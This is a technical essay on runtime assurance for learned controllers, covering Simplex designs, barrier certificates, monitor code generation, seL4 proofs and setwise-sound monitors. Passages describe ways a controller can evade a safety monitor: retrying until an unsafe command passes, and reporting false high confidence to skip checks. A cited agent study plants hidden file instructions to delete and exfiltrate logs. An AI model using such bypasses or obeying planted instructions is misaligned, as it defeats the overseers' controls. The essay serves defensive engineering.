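A *barrier certificate* is a formula *h* that proves the fallback controller safe without calculating the machine's paths. It must be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is not negative, the machine's motion under the fallback controller must satisfy the guardrail condition, ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0. A machine that starts with *h* above zero then never reaches an unsafe state. A certificate guarantees that the fallback controller's own command satisfies the condition, whereas a control barrier function guarantees only that some permitted command does. For the vehicle, h = 2d − v² is a certificate for full braking, because full braking keeps *h* constant.

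*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022), later published as Barrier-based Simplex, uses a certificate both to verify the fallback controller and to decide when to switch controllers. To find a certificate, a program starts from a Lyapunov function and gradually enlarges the region it covers. At each step, the program proves that certain polynomials are never negative by rewriting them as sums of squares. This works only if the equations of motion are polynomials or can be converted into them. A second method trains a small neural network as a candidate certificate. Another program then either proves the candidate valid or finds a state where it fails, in which case training continues from there.

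To decide whether to switch, the monitor predicts *h* at the end of the control period from its present value and rates of change, using a Taylor series:

h(T) ≈ h + ḣT + ḧT²/2 + …

For the vehicle, the series stops after three terms and is exact:

h(T) = h − 2v(1 + u)T − u(1 + u)T²

At 8 metres and 3.5 metres per second, with a half-second period, full thrust gives −3.75, so the monitor switches. Coasting gives 0.25, so the optimiser keeps control. The probe step led to the same decisions.

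For most machines the series never ends. Damare and colleagues cut it off and subtract the largest error that the missing terms could cause anywhere in the machine's working range. The monitor switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the machine could leave its working range within one period, because the error limit doesn't apply outside it. Engineers derive these formulas in advance, so the monitor only has to evaluate them. An earlier design had to run a reachability calculation in every period.

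The published proof has a gap because it treats the predicted value of *h* at the end of the period as a lower limit for the whole period, but *h* can fall below zero and recover before the period ends. Suppose the vehicle is 7.5 millimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 0.1 metres per second, and the optimiser brakes at half strength for half a second. Full braking would stop the vehicle within 5 millimetres, but half-strength braking takes 10. The vehicle goes 2.5 millimetres past the wall, reverses, and ends the period 20 millimetres from it on the safe side. The series predicts an *h* of 0.0175, so the monitor approves the command. To prevent this, the monitor would have to use the lowest value of *h* during the period, or the designer would have to make the wall a limit of the working range.

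As written, the switching logic also skips the safety test in the period when it returns control to the optimiser, so the optimiser's first command after a takeover goes unchecked. Both faults are easy to fix once noticed.

Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network that can run with or without the main grid. The optimiser was a neural network controlling the voltage from solar panels, and the fallback controller was a type that has long been standard in power engineering. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts, and the control period was 3.2 milliseconds.

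To test the switch, the team replaced the network with a program that pushed the voltage steadily upwards. On average over 100 runs, the monitor took over about three control periods before the voltage would have exceeded the limit, when the voltage was 0.46 per cent below it, so the monitor was only slightly conservative.

In the simplest of three network layouts, the neural network settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback controller. An attack program then took 100,000 ordinary starting states and searched close to them for others from which the network would issue a dangerous command. It found eight, six and five such states in the three layouts. All of them led to a violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the monitor in place.

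The certificate came from a model that omits noise and the dynamics of transmission lines. The simulator's voltage differed from the model's by up to 0.21 per cent, less than half the margin at which the monitor switched. But the proof does not account for this difference, and Damare and colleagues leave noise to future work.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so it would have rejected the faulty step in the microgrid proof. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center used a proof assistant called PVS to prove a general theorem about Simplex.

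They describe the machine and its software together as a *hybrid program*, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations for the machine's motion. In simplified form, the whole design fits on one line:

((?M ; optimiser) ∪ (?¬M ; fallback))*

The question mark marks a test, the semicolon means "then", ∪ marks a choice, and the star means any number of repetitions. If the monitor's condition *M* holds, the optimiser drives; otherwise, the fallback controller does. While the optimiser drives, the monitor must test *M* again at least every τ seconds.

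The theorem concerns a safety rule *S* and a handover condition *G*. The designer chooses *G* to describe states in which the fallback controller can safely take over, and then has to prove three premises:

- At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
- After the optimiser has driven from a safe state, with checks at least every τ seconds, *S* still holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
- From any state in which *G* holds, the fallback controller maintains *S* however long it drives.

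*S* therefore holds after every possible run of the complete system. A run can end at any moment, so *S* also holds between checks.

In the team's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop within a distance *L*, which ends a set distance short of a wall. The optimiser can be any function that produces an acceleration between zero and *A*. The fallback controller brakes at rate *A*. At handover, the vehicle must have covered no more than *L*/2 and be moving no faster than √(*AL*). Braking from that speed takes a distance of exactly *L*/2, so the vehicle stops within *L*.

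If *A* is 1 metre per second per second and *L* is 8 metres, the fallback controller must take over within the first 4 metres, at no more than 2.83 metres per second. With a check every half second, the monitor has to switch to the fallback once the vehicle has travelled 2.71 metres. A vehicle under full acceleration that passes this point just after a check will reach 4 metres, at 2.83 metres per second, by the next check.

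While building the proof, the team discovered that τ must not exceed √(L/A), which is 2.83 seconds here. A vehicle accelerating from rest reaches the halfway point in that time, so a monitor that checked less often could miss the last chance to stop it. PVS checks only its own files, not the article about them, and the article's formula for the switching position is correct only when *A* is 1.

The example assumes exact sensor readings and brakes that reach full strength immediately. It also assumes that the optimiser cannot accelerate the vehicle at more than *A*, which the motor's limits or a clamp would have to ensure. The theorem does not cover the monitor's code, but it sets the deadline, τ, that the code must meet.

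*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up by the same team, adds a rule for returning control. The designer must also prove that *M* holds whenever the optimiser gets control back, which closes the kind of gap found in the microgrid's switching logic. Another rule shows that some run of the machine gets back to a state in which *M* holds, but not that every run does, so the optimiser could still remain locked out.

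The paper applies these rules to three drones. One follows another drone, one moves sideways to avoid oncoming traffic, and one must stay inside a circular area. In the last example, the optimiser flies the drone within an inner circle, and the fallback controller turns it back towards the centre when it leaves that circle. The ring around the inner circle must be as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus the diameter of the drone's turn. For a drone that flies at 28 metres per second, turns at 0.2 radians per second and is checked every second, the ring must be 28 + 280 = 308 metres wide. More frequent checks would therefore save little space. The models leave out wind, and the oncoming aircraft never turns.

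### Generating the monitor's code

Engineers still have to turn the switching rule into a program. They can write the rule as a few formulas in a *monitor specification language*, and a compiler generates the program from them.

Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, used a language called RTLola for a system that helps air taxis avoid other aircraft. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, but these reports can be wrong or forged, so the monitor compares them with a second sensor. One requirement is to validate the reports every ten seconds. The team's specification for it, with the names shortened, looks like this:

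```
input report_time : Float64
output fresh @10s := report_time.aggregate(over: 10s, using: count) >= 1
trigger ¬fresh "No recent report"
```

The first line declares a stream of incoming data. Every ten seconds, the second line counts the reports from the previous ten seconds and tests whether there was at least one. The third line raises an alarm if there was none.

This specification is weaker than the requirement. If one report arrives 0.1 seconds after the start and the next at 19.9 seconds, each ten-second window contains a report, so the monitor raises no alarm during a gap of almost 20 seconds. Running the test every second would limit the undetected gap to about 11 seconds.

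Before generating any code, the RTLola compiler checks that no stream's current value depends on itself, because such a value would be undefined. It also works out the order in which to evaluate the streams and how many past values each one needs, so engineers know the memory requirement in advance. The compiler does not calculate the program's longest running time, which depends on the processor, so engineers have to analyse it separately.

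Torens and colleagues argue that generating code automatically ensures that it matches the specification, but this is true only if the compiler is correct. In their printed example, the specification takes the arctangent of 370.4/(r − 370.4), where *r* is a distance in metres. The code lacks the parentheses and subtracts the arctangent of 370.4 from 370.4/r. At 10 kilometres, the specification gives 0.038 and the code gives −1.53. Someone may have introduced the mistake while preparing the figure. Another printed specification has a comparison the wrong way round, so it raises an alarm when the error is acceptable, and even a perfect compiler would reproduce that mistake.

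To help reviewers find such errors, the generated code contains comments that link each part to the specification. Torens and colleagues also cite earlier work on verified compilation.

R2U2, another monitoring tool, uses *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) uses it to monitor a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft by camera. The alarm is meant to sound if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. The formula requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less, within nine seconds. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so the formula as printed would raise an alarm immediately. A better version would require that whenever the error exceeds 10 degrees, it falls to 8 or less within nine seconds. R2U2 typically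 runs once or ten times a second, and the designer has to allow for the delay between checks when deciding how early to switch.

NASA's Copilot language, like RTLola, describes a monitor as a set of data streams. It generates C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and does a fixed amount of work at each step. Engineers still need the processor's timing to calculate how many milliseconds each step takes.

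### Proofs about separation kernels

A correct monitor also needs protection from the optimiser, which on a shared computer may come from a separation kernel. Zhao (2015), in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*, lists four properties to prove:

- **Data separation:** a program in one partition cannot change another partition's data or command its devices.
- **Information flow:** data pass between partitions only through authorised channels.
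- **Temporal separation:** one partition's use of a shared resource does not affect the service that others get from it.
- **Fault isolation:** a failure in one partition does not spread to another.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* how the kernel's proofs fit together. The central proof shows that the C code behaves as its specification requires. Other proofs show that the specification protects each program's data from unauthorised changes and disclosure, and keeps its resources available. For some processors, a separate tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler.

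The first proof of the C code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. According to Zhao, the team found 16 bugs in the code through testing and another 144 during verification.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs rely on the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, cache management, and the hardware. They also assume that devices with direct memory access (DMA) do not misuse it. According to the foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version accounts for an IOMMU, so the proofs do not rule out the DMA route described earlier. The proofs also apply only when the kernel uses a single processor core, so they would not cover the four-core arrangement that ran the Furuta pendulum.

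One of these assumptions, that cache operations were correct, turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug that let a program with enough permissions crash the kernel by requesting a cache operation on a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel did not check whether the page was still in use. The proofs missed the bug because of the assumption, so it affected verified versions on 32-bit Arm processors. For the next release, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers audited code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic reported some of the problems they fixed.

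The proofs also do not show that the kernel responds in time. For that, engineers need an upper bound on its *worst-case execution time* (WCET), the longest it can take to handle a request. Researchers calculated one for seL4 in 2011, but the analysis later became unusable because nobody maintained the tool and Arm stopped publishing the timing of its processors' instructions. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues are rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V, an open processor design (*Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, 2026).

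Their tool can now analyse the whole kernel, but it uses placeholder values for instruction times and assumes that every loop runs ten times. It gives a worst case of about 21 million processor cycles. At one billion cycles per second, that would take about 21 milliseconds, more than five control periods of the Furuta pendulum. Sillitoe and colleagues call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it includes paths through the code that may never run. They expect to have proven instruction times in early 2027.

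This timing analysis matters even for the version of seL4 that gives each program a time budget. In 2026, engineers proved that this version's C code matches its specification on RISC-V. The kernel can therefore enforce the budgets correctly, but engineers do not yet have the sound timing figures they need to calculate whether a monitor will meet its deadline.

### Testing and fault injection

Tests run the real code on the real processor, so they can reveal problems that a proof's assumptions exclude. But ordinary operation tests a safety layer very little, because a good optimiser rarely triggers it. The microgrid's neural network never triggered the switch in 300 ordinary runs, so those runs gave no evidence that the switch worked.

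*Fault injection* means causing faults deliberately and checking the response. The program that pushed the microgrid's voltage upwards was a simple example. For the vehicle approaching the wall, a set of tests might include:

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The optimiser requests full thrust in every period | The fallback controller takes over before the vehicle leaves the safe set |
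| The optimiser stops answering | The fallback controller's command reaches the motors on time |
| The optimiser tries to overwrite the speed limit | The hardware blocks the write, and the limit stays the same |
| The optimiser floods the shared memory with requests | The monitor still finishes on time |
| A bit flips in the monitor's stored speed limit | A checksum reveals the error, and the vehicle stops |

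Fault injection can also measure very small failure rates. Suppose the optimiser alone would cause one crash every 1,000 hours, and the target is one every billion hours. The safety layer can then miss at most one dangerous fault in a million. By the reasoning used earlier for flight hours, three million injected faults without a miss would demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence. A fast simulator could run that many tests. But the result applies only if the injected faults occur in the same proportions as real ones, and it covers the hardware only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the hardware accurately.

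Engineers can also direct tests to the states where they will learn most. In a study by He and colleagues, a statistical program chose starting positions for the taxiing aircraft near the boundary between success and failure. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, about half stayed within 40, and all within 50. At 40 feet, runs that began left of the line succeeded much more often than those that began right of it. The team suggests using this result to examine the training data, the camera's position and the controller.

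### From the model to the machine

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. Suppose every step of the wall proof is correct, but worn brakes deliver only 90 per cent of the strength it assumes. The proof permits a speed of 4 metres per second at 8 metres from the wall. The vehicle now needs 8.9 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

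The remedy is to prove safety for a range of machines. If the model assumes only that the brakes deliver at least 90 per cent of their rated strength, the speed limit at 8 metres falls to 3.79 metres per second. The proof then covers every vehicle whose brakes are at least that strong. A wider range covers more vehicles and road conditions but makes the monitor take over sooner.

No proof can establish that the brakes will stay within the range. Jäger and colleagues had to find the margin for their real delivery robot by experiment.

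Engineers can work out from the proof what to measure. For the vehicle, this includes the weakest braking force, the longest delay between checks and the largest sensor error. They will need to measure the braking force again as the brakes wear.

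## When does safety stop depending on the optimiser?

The safety argument for the vehicle at the wall holds for any optimiser, because it assumes only that the motors keep every command between −1 and 1. Engineers can therefore retrain the optimiser, or replace it with a different program, without repeating the argument. This is the main advantage that runtime assurance is meant to offer. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when a monitor provides this advantage, and that a common kind of monitor does not.

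### Retrying until a command passes

Many monitors check each proposed command separately, using a test that is sometimes wrong. The test might be a learned model that scores commands, or a batch of simulations with random disturbances. Engineers tune it so that any given unsafe command has a small chance of passing, say 5 per cent.

The abstract counterexample of Wan and colleagues can be applied to a robot looking for a way through a row of obstacles with ten gaps, all too narrow. A sensor measures each gap once, with an independent random error, and the monitor admits a gap if the reading is wide enough. The monitor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly admitting each gap. The optimiser proposes one gap after another, and the robot drives into the first that the monitor admits. The chance that the monitor correctly rejects all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, so the robot drives into a gap that is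 too narrow with probability 0.40. With 50 gaps, the probability is 0.92.

This can happen even if the optimiser isn't malicious, because planners normally try something else after a rejection, and many learned controllers generate a batch of candidates and use one that passes.

If the monitor's errors are independent and each unsafe command passes with probability α, at least one of *k* unsafe commands passes with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. Other patterns of error give different results. If every test relies on the same faulty reading, the errors all happen together and retrying makes no difference. The worst case is when no two errors ever coincide, because each new attempt then adds the full 5 per cent:

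| Unsafe commands tried | Errors always coincide | Independent errors | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1 |

If a monitor tests commands in random simulations, an optimiser can get an unsafe command accepted just by resubmitting it. Suppose a drone's commands must be safe in every gust that its designers allow for, and the monitor accepts any command that survives 100 randomly chosen gusts. A command that would crash the drone in 3 per cent of gusts passes 4.8 per cent of the time. If the optimiser submits it 50 times and the monitor draws new gusts each time, it has a 91 per cent chance of passing at least once. Reusing the same 100 gusts would prevent this, but the optimiser could then try slightly different commands until one happened to survive those gusts.

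A stricter test solves the problem only if engineers know how many commands the optimiser will try. For 50 commands, α would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes the same need for a correction when a program tests 1,000 candidate solutions on a million random scenarios and picks the best. The winner is the candidate most likely to have been lucky, so its measured success rate tends to be too high. The correction is small with this much data. Under a standard statistical bound, the margin of error is 0.12 percentage points for one candidate and 0.22 for 1,000. But if a control program can retry without limit, engineers have no fixed number of attempts to correct for.

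### Certifying a whole set

Safety stops depending on the optimiser if engineers fix the set of acceptable commands before the optimiser proposes anything, and control the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. Wan and colleagues call a monitor *setwise sound* if that probability is below a stated level. In the ten-gap example, the probability is 40 per cent from the start, and retrying cannot raise it. Lowering it to 5 per cent would require a test that errs on each gap only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

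For the vehicle 8 metres from the wall, moving at 3.5 metres per second with a half-second control period, the set contains every command from −1 to 0.066. If the optimiser tries 1, then 0.9, then 0.8 and so on, the first to pass is 0, which is safe. If the distance reading could be wrong by 0.2 metres, every command in the set must also be safe at 7.8 metres. The upper limit then drops to −0.04, so the vehicle has to brake slightly.

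A fixed rule applied to a fixed estimate of the machine's state implicitly defines a set of commands, so the monitor doesn't have to list them. The probe step therefore qualifies even though it checks one command at a time.

### The separation theorem

A command counts as unsafe here if carrying it out would break a rule or leave the fallback controller unable to take over. The first half of the theorem concerns a single control period. It compares all possible optimisers, including one that knows the machine's true state and the monitor's certified set:

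highest probability that an unsafe proposal is carried out = probability that the set contains an unsafe command

The machine carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set; otherwise, the monitor hands control to the fallback controller. An unsafe proposal can therefore get through only when the set is faulty, meaning that it contains an unsafe command, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The two sides are equal because an optimiser could propose an unsafe command from the set whenever there is one, and would then get an unsafe command through every time the set is faulty.

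Setwise soundness is therefore necessary and sufficient for limiting how often any optimiser can get an unsafe command through. Tuning on individual commands cannot replace it.

The second half covers a whole task of *T* control periods:

probability that any rule is broken ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Each α is an upper limit on the probability of a faulty set in its period, whatever happened in earlier periods. The last term, η, is the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails, for example because of a rare gust that the fallback controller cannot handle.

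If no set is faulty and the design-time argument holds, then in every period the machine either carries out a safe command or switches to a fallback controller that can still take over, so it breaks no rule. An accident therefore requires at least one faulty set or a failure of the design-time argument, and its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. None of these probabilities depends on which optimiser is running, so the bound holds even if someone replaces the optimiser with a hostile one mid-task.

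Setwise soundness, together with the other conditions, is sufficient to prevent accidents but not necessary, because a command that counts as unsafe may still do no harm. For example, when the wall is 8 metres away, the fallback controller that brakes at half strength can stop the vehicle in time only from 2.83 metres per second or less. If a faulty monitor lets the vehicle reach 3.5 metres per second at that distance, the optimiser may still brake at full strength and stop in about 6.1 metres, but avoiding an accident then depends on the optimiser.

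The classical designs are special cases. Simplex, as engineers usually analyse it, has one proposal per period, an exactly known state and a fixed switching rule, so only η remains. A barrier-function guardrail's inequalities and a shield's table of permitted actions each define a certified set. Retry inflation didn't arise in the classical analyses because they covered only one proposal at a time.

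### Why the check should be deterministic

To apply the theorem to a machine with imperfect sensors, the monitor calculates a region that should contain the machine's true state. It then accepts only commands that are safe for every state in the region. The bound becomes

probability that any rule is broken ≤ Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

Γ is the probability that the true state leaves the region at any time during the task. Each ε is the probability that the check accepts a command that is unsafe for some state in the region.

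With a 50-millisecond control period, the monitor makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so the ε terms add up quickly. Keeping their sum below one in a billion per hour would require the check to err less than once in 72 trillion decisions, which no team could demonstrate by testing.

If the check is deterministic and correctly tests every command against the whole region, every ε is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. If the region contains the true state, every command that passes is safe, however many the optimiser tries. If it doesn't, Γ already includes the failure. Engineers prove once, at design time, that the check is correct, and all the remaining statistical risk lies in estimating the state.

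The region must be reliable as a whole. If a monitor estimates 13 quantities and gives each a separate 95 per cent interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51 per cent of the time when the errors are independent. Relying on separate intervals repeats the mistake of testing commands one by one. Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve when its sensors cannot distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one.

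When a check is sound, giving it more candidates can improve performance without letting bad ones through. *Executor-aware Candidate Selection via a Feasibility Certificate* (2026) describes a check that a robot can carry out a planned motion. When the planner offered 40 candidates instead of 5, the share of situations with at least one certified candidate rose from 36.6 to 52.9 per cent. Among the 8,400 candidates in the larger pools, a reference calculation found no certified candidate that was infeasible. The check concerned feasibility, not safety, but a sound safety check should behave the same way.

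### The no-bypass rule

The theorem requires that the machine carry out only proposals in the certified set, and that the optimiser have no other route to the motors. If the optimiser can write to the motors directly with probability *p*, the chance of an unsafe action is at least *p* times the rate at which the optimiser chooses unsafe commands, and nothing limits that rate. On a shared computer, memory protection and exclusive device ownership must enforce this rule.

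The monitor's own logic can also let the optimiser bypass it. Suppose the monitor skips its check when the optimiser reports that it is 99 per cent confident. An optimiser that always reports 99 per cent then has full control. A bad training process could produce such an optimiser by accident, since a network rewarded for avoiding takeovers by the monitor might learn to report high confidence in everything.

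Information from the optimiser is harmless if it can only make the certified set smaller. The monitor may hand over control early when the optimiser reports low confidence, or consider only the commands the optimiser suggests. But it must never admit a command because the optimiser rates it as safe.

Some monitors depend on the optimiser in a less obvious way. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that learned failure detectors may use features computed by the robot's own neural network. Retraining the network can change both these features and the situations the robot encounters, so engineers have to test the detector again. The survey also warns against raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions, because this can hide a decline in safety.

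### One monitor, seven controllers

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) tested this kind of independence on software instead of a physical machine. Each controller had to make an authorised change to a protected directory in a simulated file system. They defined harm as an irreversible action, such as deleting files in that directory without confirmation. The monitor used a table of permitted actions for each situation, which they built from the logs of a simple scripted program.

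Seven controllers then ran behind the same monitor. One was the scripted program, and the other six used language models of three sizes, each at two settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and send them out. When the monitor blocked an action, the model could try again, but a fourth refusal in a row ended the task.

Without the monitor, the controllers caused harm in 0 to 84.7 per cent of runs. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 runs, which is consistent with an average rate of up to 0.29 per cent. Retrying after a refusal also improved performance. One model's task completion rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent because it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

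Baheri and Wei also tried a certificate that covered only the scripted program. It correctly gave that program a risk of zero, and the monitor blocked nothing, but a hostile controller behind the same monitor caused harm every time. Their own certificate covers any controller, as long as the environment, the interface, the permissions, the description of each situation and the definition of harm stay the same. The description must also include everything that affects what happens next. Checking it against logs can reveal that something is missing, but can't prove that it is complete.

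### What must still be true

The bound does not guarantee good performance. A poor optimiser triggers more takeovers, and η has to allow for this. Suppose the fallback controller fails to start once in every million takeovers. If the old optimiser triggered one takeover a day, there would be about four failures in 100 million hours. A new optimiser that triggered a takeover in every other 50-millisecond period would cause 36,000 takeovers an hour, with a 3.5 per cent chance of a failure in the first hour. An η based on the old optimiser's record would be wrong for the new one. Engineers can limit the number of takeovers, for example by leaving the fallback controller in charge after the tenth. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the optimiser's safety rather than replace it.

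The other assumptions concern the machine and the trusted part. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists these conditions for staying in a safe set: a safe initial state, a valid barrier function and model, feasible commands and consistent timing.

The safety argument applies only to a machine that starts in the safe set, because it shows only that such a machine stays there. If engineers switch the monitor on when the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second, the monitor rejects every proposal and brakes fully, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 3 metres per second. A machine can also start outside the safe set when a person hands over control or a computer restarts. The trusted part therefore has to check that the machine is in the safe set before it lets the optimiser begin.

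**The model must be valid and disturbances must be bounded.** Wind stronger than the model allows can make a certified command unsafe, as worn brakes could in the earlier example. Going back to an older optimiser doesn't help. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that restoring an earlier policy cannot undo a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

A new optimiser can also expose an existing error in the model. Suppose engineers tested the brakes only up to 2 metres per second because the old optimiser never drove faster. The monitor allows 4 metres per second at 8 metres from the wall, and the new optimiser drives at that speed. The bound holds for both optimisers only if the model is valid in every state the monitor allows, including those the old optimiser never reached.

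**Timely execution.** A command can be safe when the guardrail starts calculating it but unsafe by the time it reaches the motors, and the previous command stays in force until then. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a spacecraft approaching a target, where each command took effect 50 milliseconds after its calculation began. An ordinary barrier-function guardrail briefly violated the barrier condition, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe set.

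They tighten the barrier condition by a margin that covers the most the condition could worsen during the delay, for both the old command and the new one. With this margin, the guardrail met the condition throughout. A longer delay needs a larger margin, but the thrusters' output is limited, so with the team's settings no margin would be enough for a delay above about 57 milliseconds. Their proof also assumes an exactly known state, a bounded disturbance and a known limit on computing time.

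Retries also take time. Jäger and colleagues timed the checks on their delivery robot, and only 12 checks as long as their slowest would fit in a 50-millisecond period. The monitor needs a limit on the number of proposals, or a deadline after which the fallback controller takes over.

**An available fallback controller.** *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) states two requirements for its own design. The stop mode must be safe indefinitely from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, and the switch must be instantaneous. If the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at exactly the limit of 4 metres per second, it will hit the wall at 0.9 metres per second if braking starts a tenth of a second late. As with slow motors, the safe set has to allow for this delay.

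Sometimes a fallback manoeuvre is unavailable by design. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements for Auto GCAS on the F-16 prevent it from pulling the aircraft up during landing, during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a system it relies on has failed. Safety then depends on the pilot again.

An optimiser can also use up a resource that the fallback controller needs, such as battery charge. Each command may look harmless, but together they can leave too little charge to get home. The monitor can prevent this only if it treats the battery level as part of the machine's state. If one program plans the route and another follows it, there may be no single monitor with all the information it needs.

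### Several optimisers, several monitors

The separation theorem covers one monitor between one optimiser and the motors. Wan and colleagues say that several monitors on different channels would require a new risk calculation.

Separate monitors can conflict even when each works correctly. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If one monitor acts first to avoid the ground, the aircraft may cross the boundary before the other can act. A single integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify and upgrade, but the logic that chooses between them becomes harder to verify.

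In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues look for a way to keep the monitors separate and still prove the whole system safe. Their example is a small simulated rover that must visit a series of targets without hitting anything or running out of power. It has no map of the obstacles or charging stations. A mission planner chooses the next target, a navigation program steers towards it, and a third component drives the wheels.

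The planner and the navigation program each have an optimiser and a fallback controller. When the battery is low, the planner's fallback controller orders the rover back to the last charging station it passed. The navigation program's fallback controller can retrace the recorded path, so engineers know how much energy the return will take, whereas they have no limit on how much it would take under the program's optimiser.

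With independent monitors, this arrangement can fail even when no component malfunctions. For example, the planner's monitor detects a low battery and commands a return. The navigation monitor detects no collision risk, so it leaves its optimiser in control. The optimiser takes a long detour, and the battery runs out.

One alternative is a single monitor for the whole rover. With *n* pairs of controllers, it would have to choose among 2ⁿ combinations (1,024 for ten pairs), and engineers would have to calculate a separate safe region for each.

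Phan and colleagues instead give each component a *contract*, which states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The main proof rule is short:

- Component 1 guarantees *q*, provided that *p* holds.
- Component 2 guarantees *p* without any condition.
- Together, they guarantee *q*.

For the rover, *q* means that the battery always holds enough energy to return to the last charging station. The planner can guarantee this if the return takes no more than (1 + *r*) times the energy spent on the way out, where *r* allows for errors in steering and measurement. The navigation program guarantees this limit whenever the planner is using its fallback controller. That guarantee relies on the third component's contract, which is that the wheels and sensors work as specified.

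The navigation program can meet its guarantee only by using its own fallback controller. A direct signal from the planner's monitor therefore makes both components switch together, which Phan and colleagues call *coordinated switching*.

The contracts also give the planner's switching rule, without any details of how the navigation program works. The rover turns back when its battery level *B* satisfies

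B ≤ E_next + E_turn + E_back + (1 + r)E_out

E_next is the most energy the rover could use before the next check, and E_back is the most it could need to undo that movement. E_turn is the energy needed to turn round, and E_out is the energy spent since the last charging station. With the team's figures and r = 0, the rover turns back when *B* falls to about 5.6 units above E_out, where a full charge is 100 units.

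In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units in its battery and reached the charging station with 0.07 left. The team takes this as a sign that the rule is not too cautious. But the simulation had no steering or measurement errors, and a return that used 0.3 per cent more energy would have emptied the battery. On a real rover, *r* would have to be above zero, so the rover would turn back sooner. The proof also assumes that the rover can stop and change speed instantly and that obstacles never move.

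The energy contract also influenced the design of the fallback controller, which calculates the speeds that best match each point recorded on the outward trip. This keeps both the path and the energy use close to those of that trip. Replaying the recorded wheel commands in reverse would let small errors build up, while driving in straight lines between recorded points would take more energy and might cut a corner into an obstacle.

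The same method can guarantee that the rover meets a deadline, which Simplex normally cannot do. In a second version, the rover has a map and must visit all its targets within a fixed time. The navigation program's fallback controller guarantees a maximum time for each leg. The planner's monitor adds up these times for the remaining targets, and both components switch to their fallback controllers when the total gets too close to the time left.

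Engineers can also use contracts to determine what to recheck after an update. If a new navigation optimiser uses the same inputs and outputs, and the monitor still enforces the contract, the planner's proof remains valid. According to Zheng and colleagues, an update that preserves a component's contract may need only local checks, while a change to the boundary between components can invalidate several safety claims at once. For example, if engineers replaced the planner and the navigation program with a single neural network, no separate navigation component would guarantee the energy limit, and they would need a new proof that the rover can return to its charging station.

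## What if the monitor's picture of the world is wrong?

The separation theorem removes the optimiser from the safety argument, but the argument still depends on the monitor's estimate of the machine's state. Suppose the vehicle in the wall example is 8 metres from the wall, but a faulty sensor reports 10. The monitor's code and proof are both correct, yet the monitor allows a speed of √20, or about 4.47, metres per second, from which the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. Even if the fallback controller brakes fully at once, the vehicle hits the wall at 2 metres per second.

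Wrong data can also make a safety layer act when there is no danger, as on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, when flight-protection software pushed an airliner's nose down.

If a sensor's error has a known limit, engineers can add a safety margin to cover it. This is much harder when a neural network estimates the state from camera images. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that a Simplex design has a second controller but no second perception system. The software that turns images into the positions of cars and pedestrians is therefore part of the trusted system, although it is as hard to verify as a learned optimiser.

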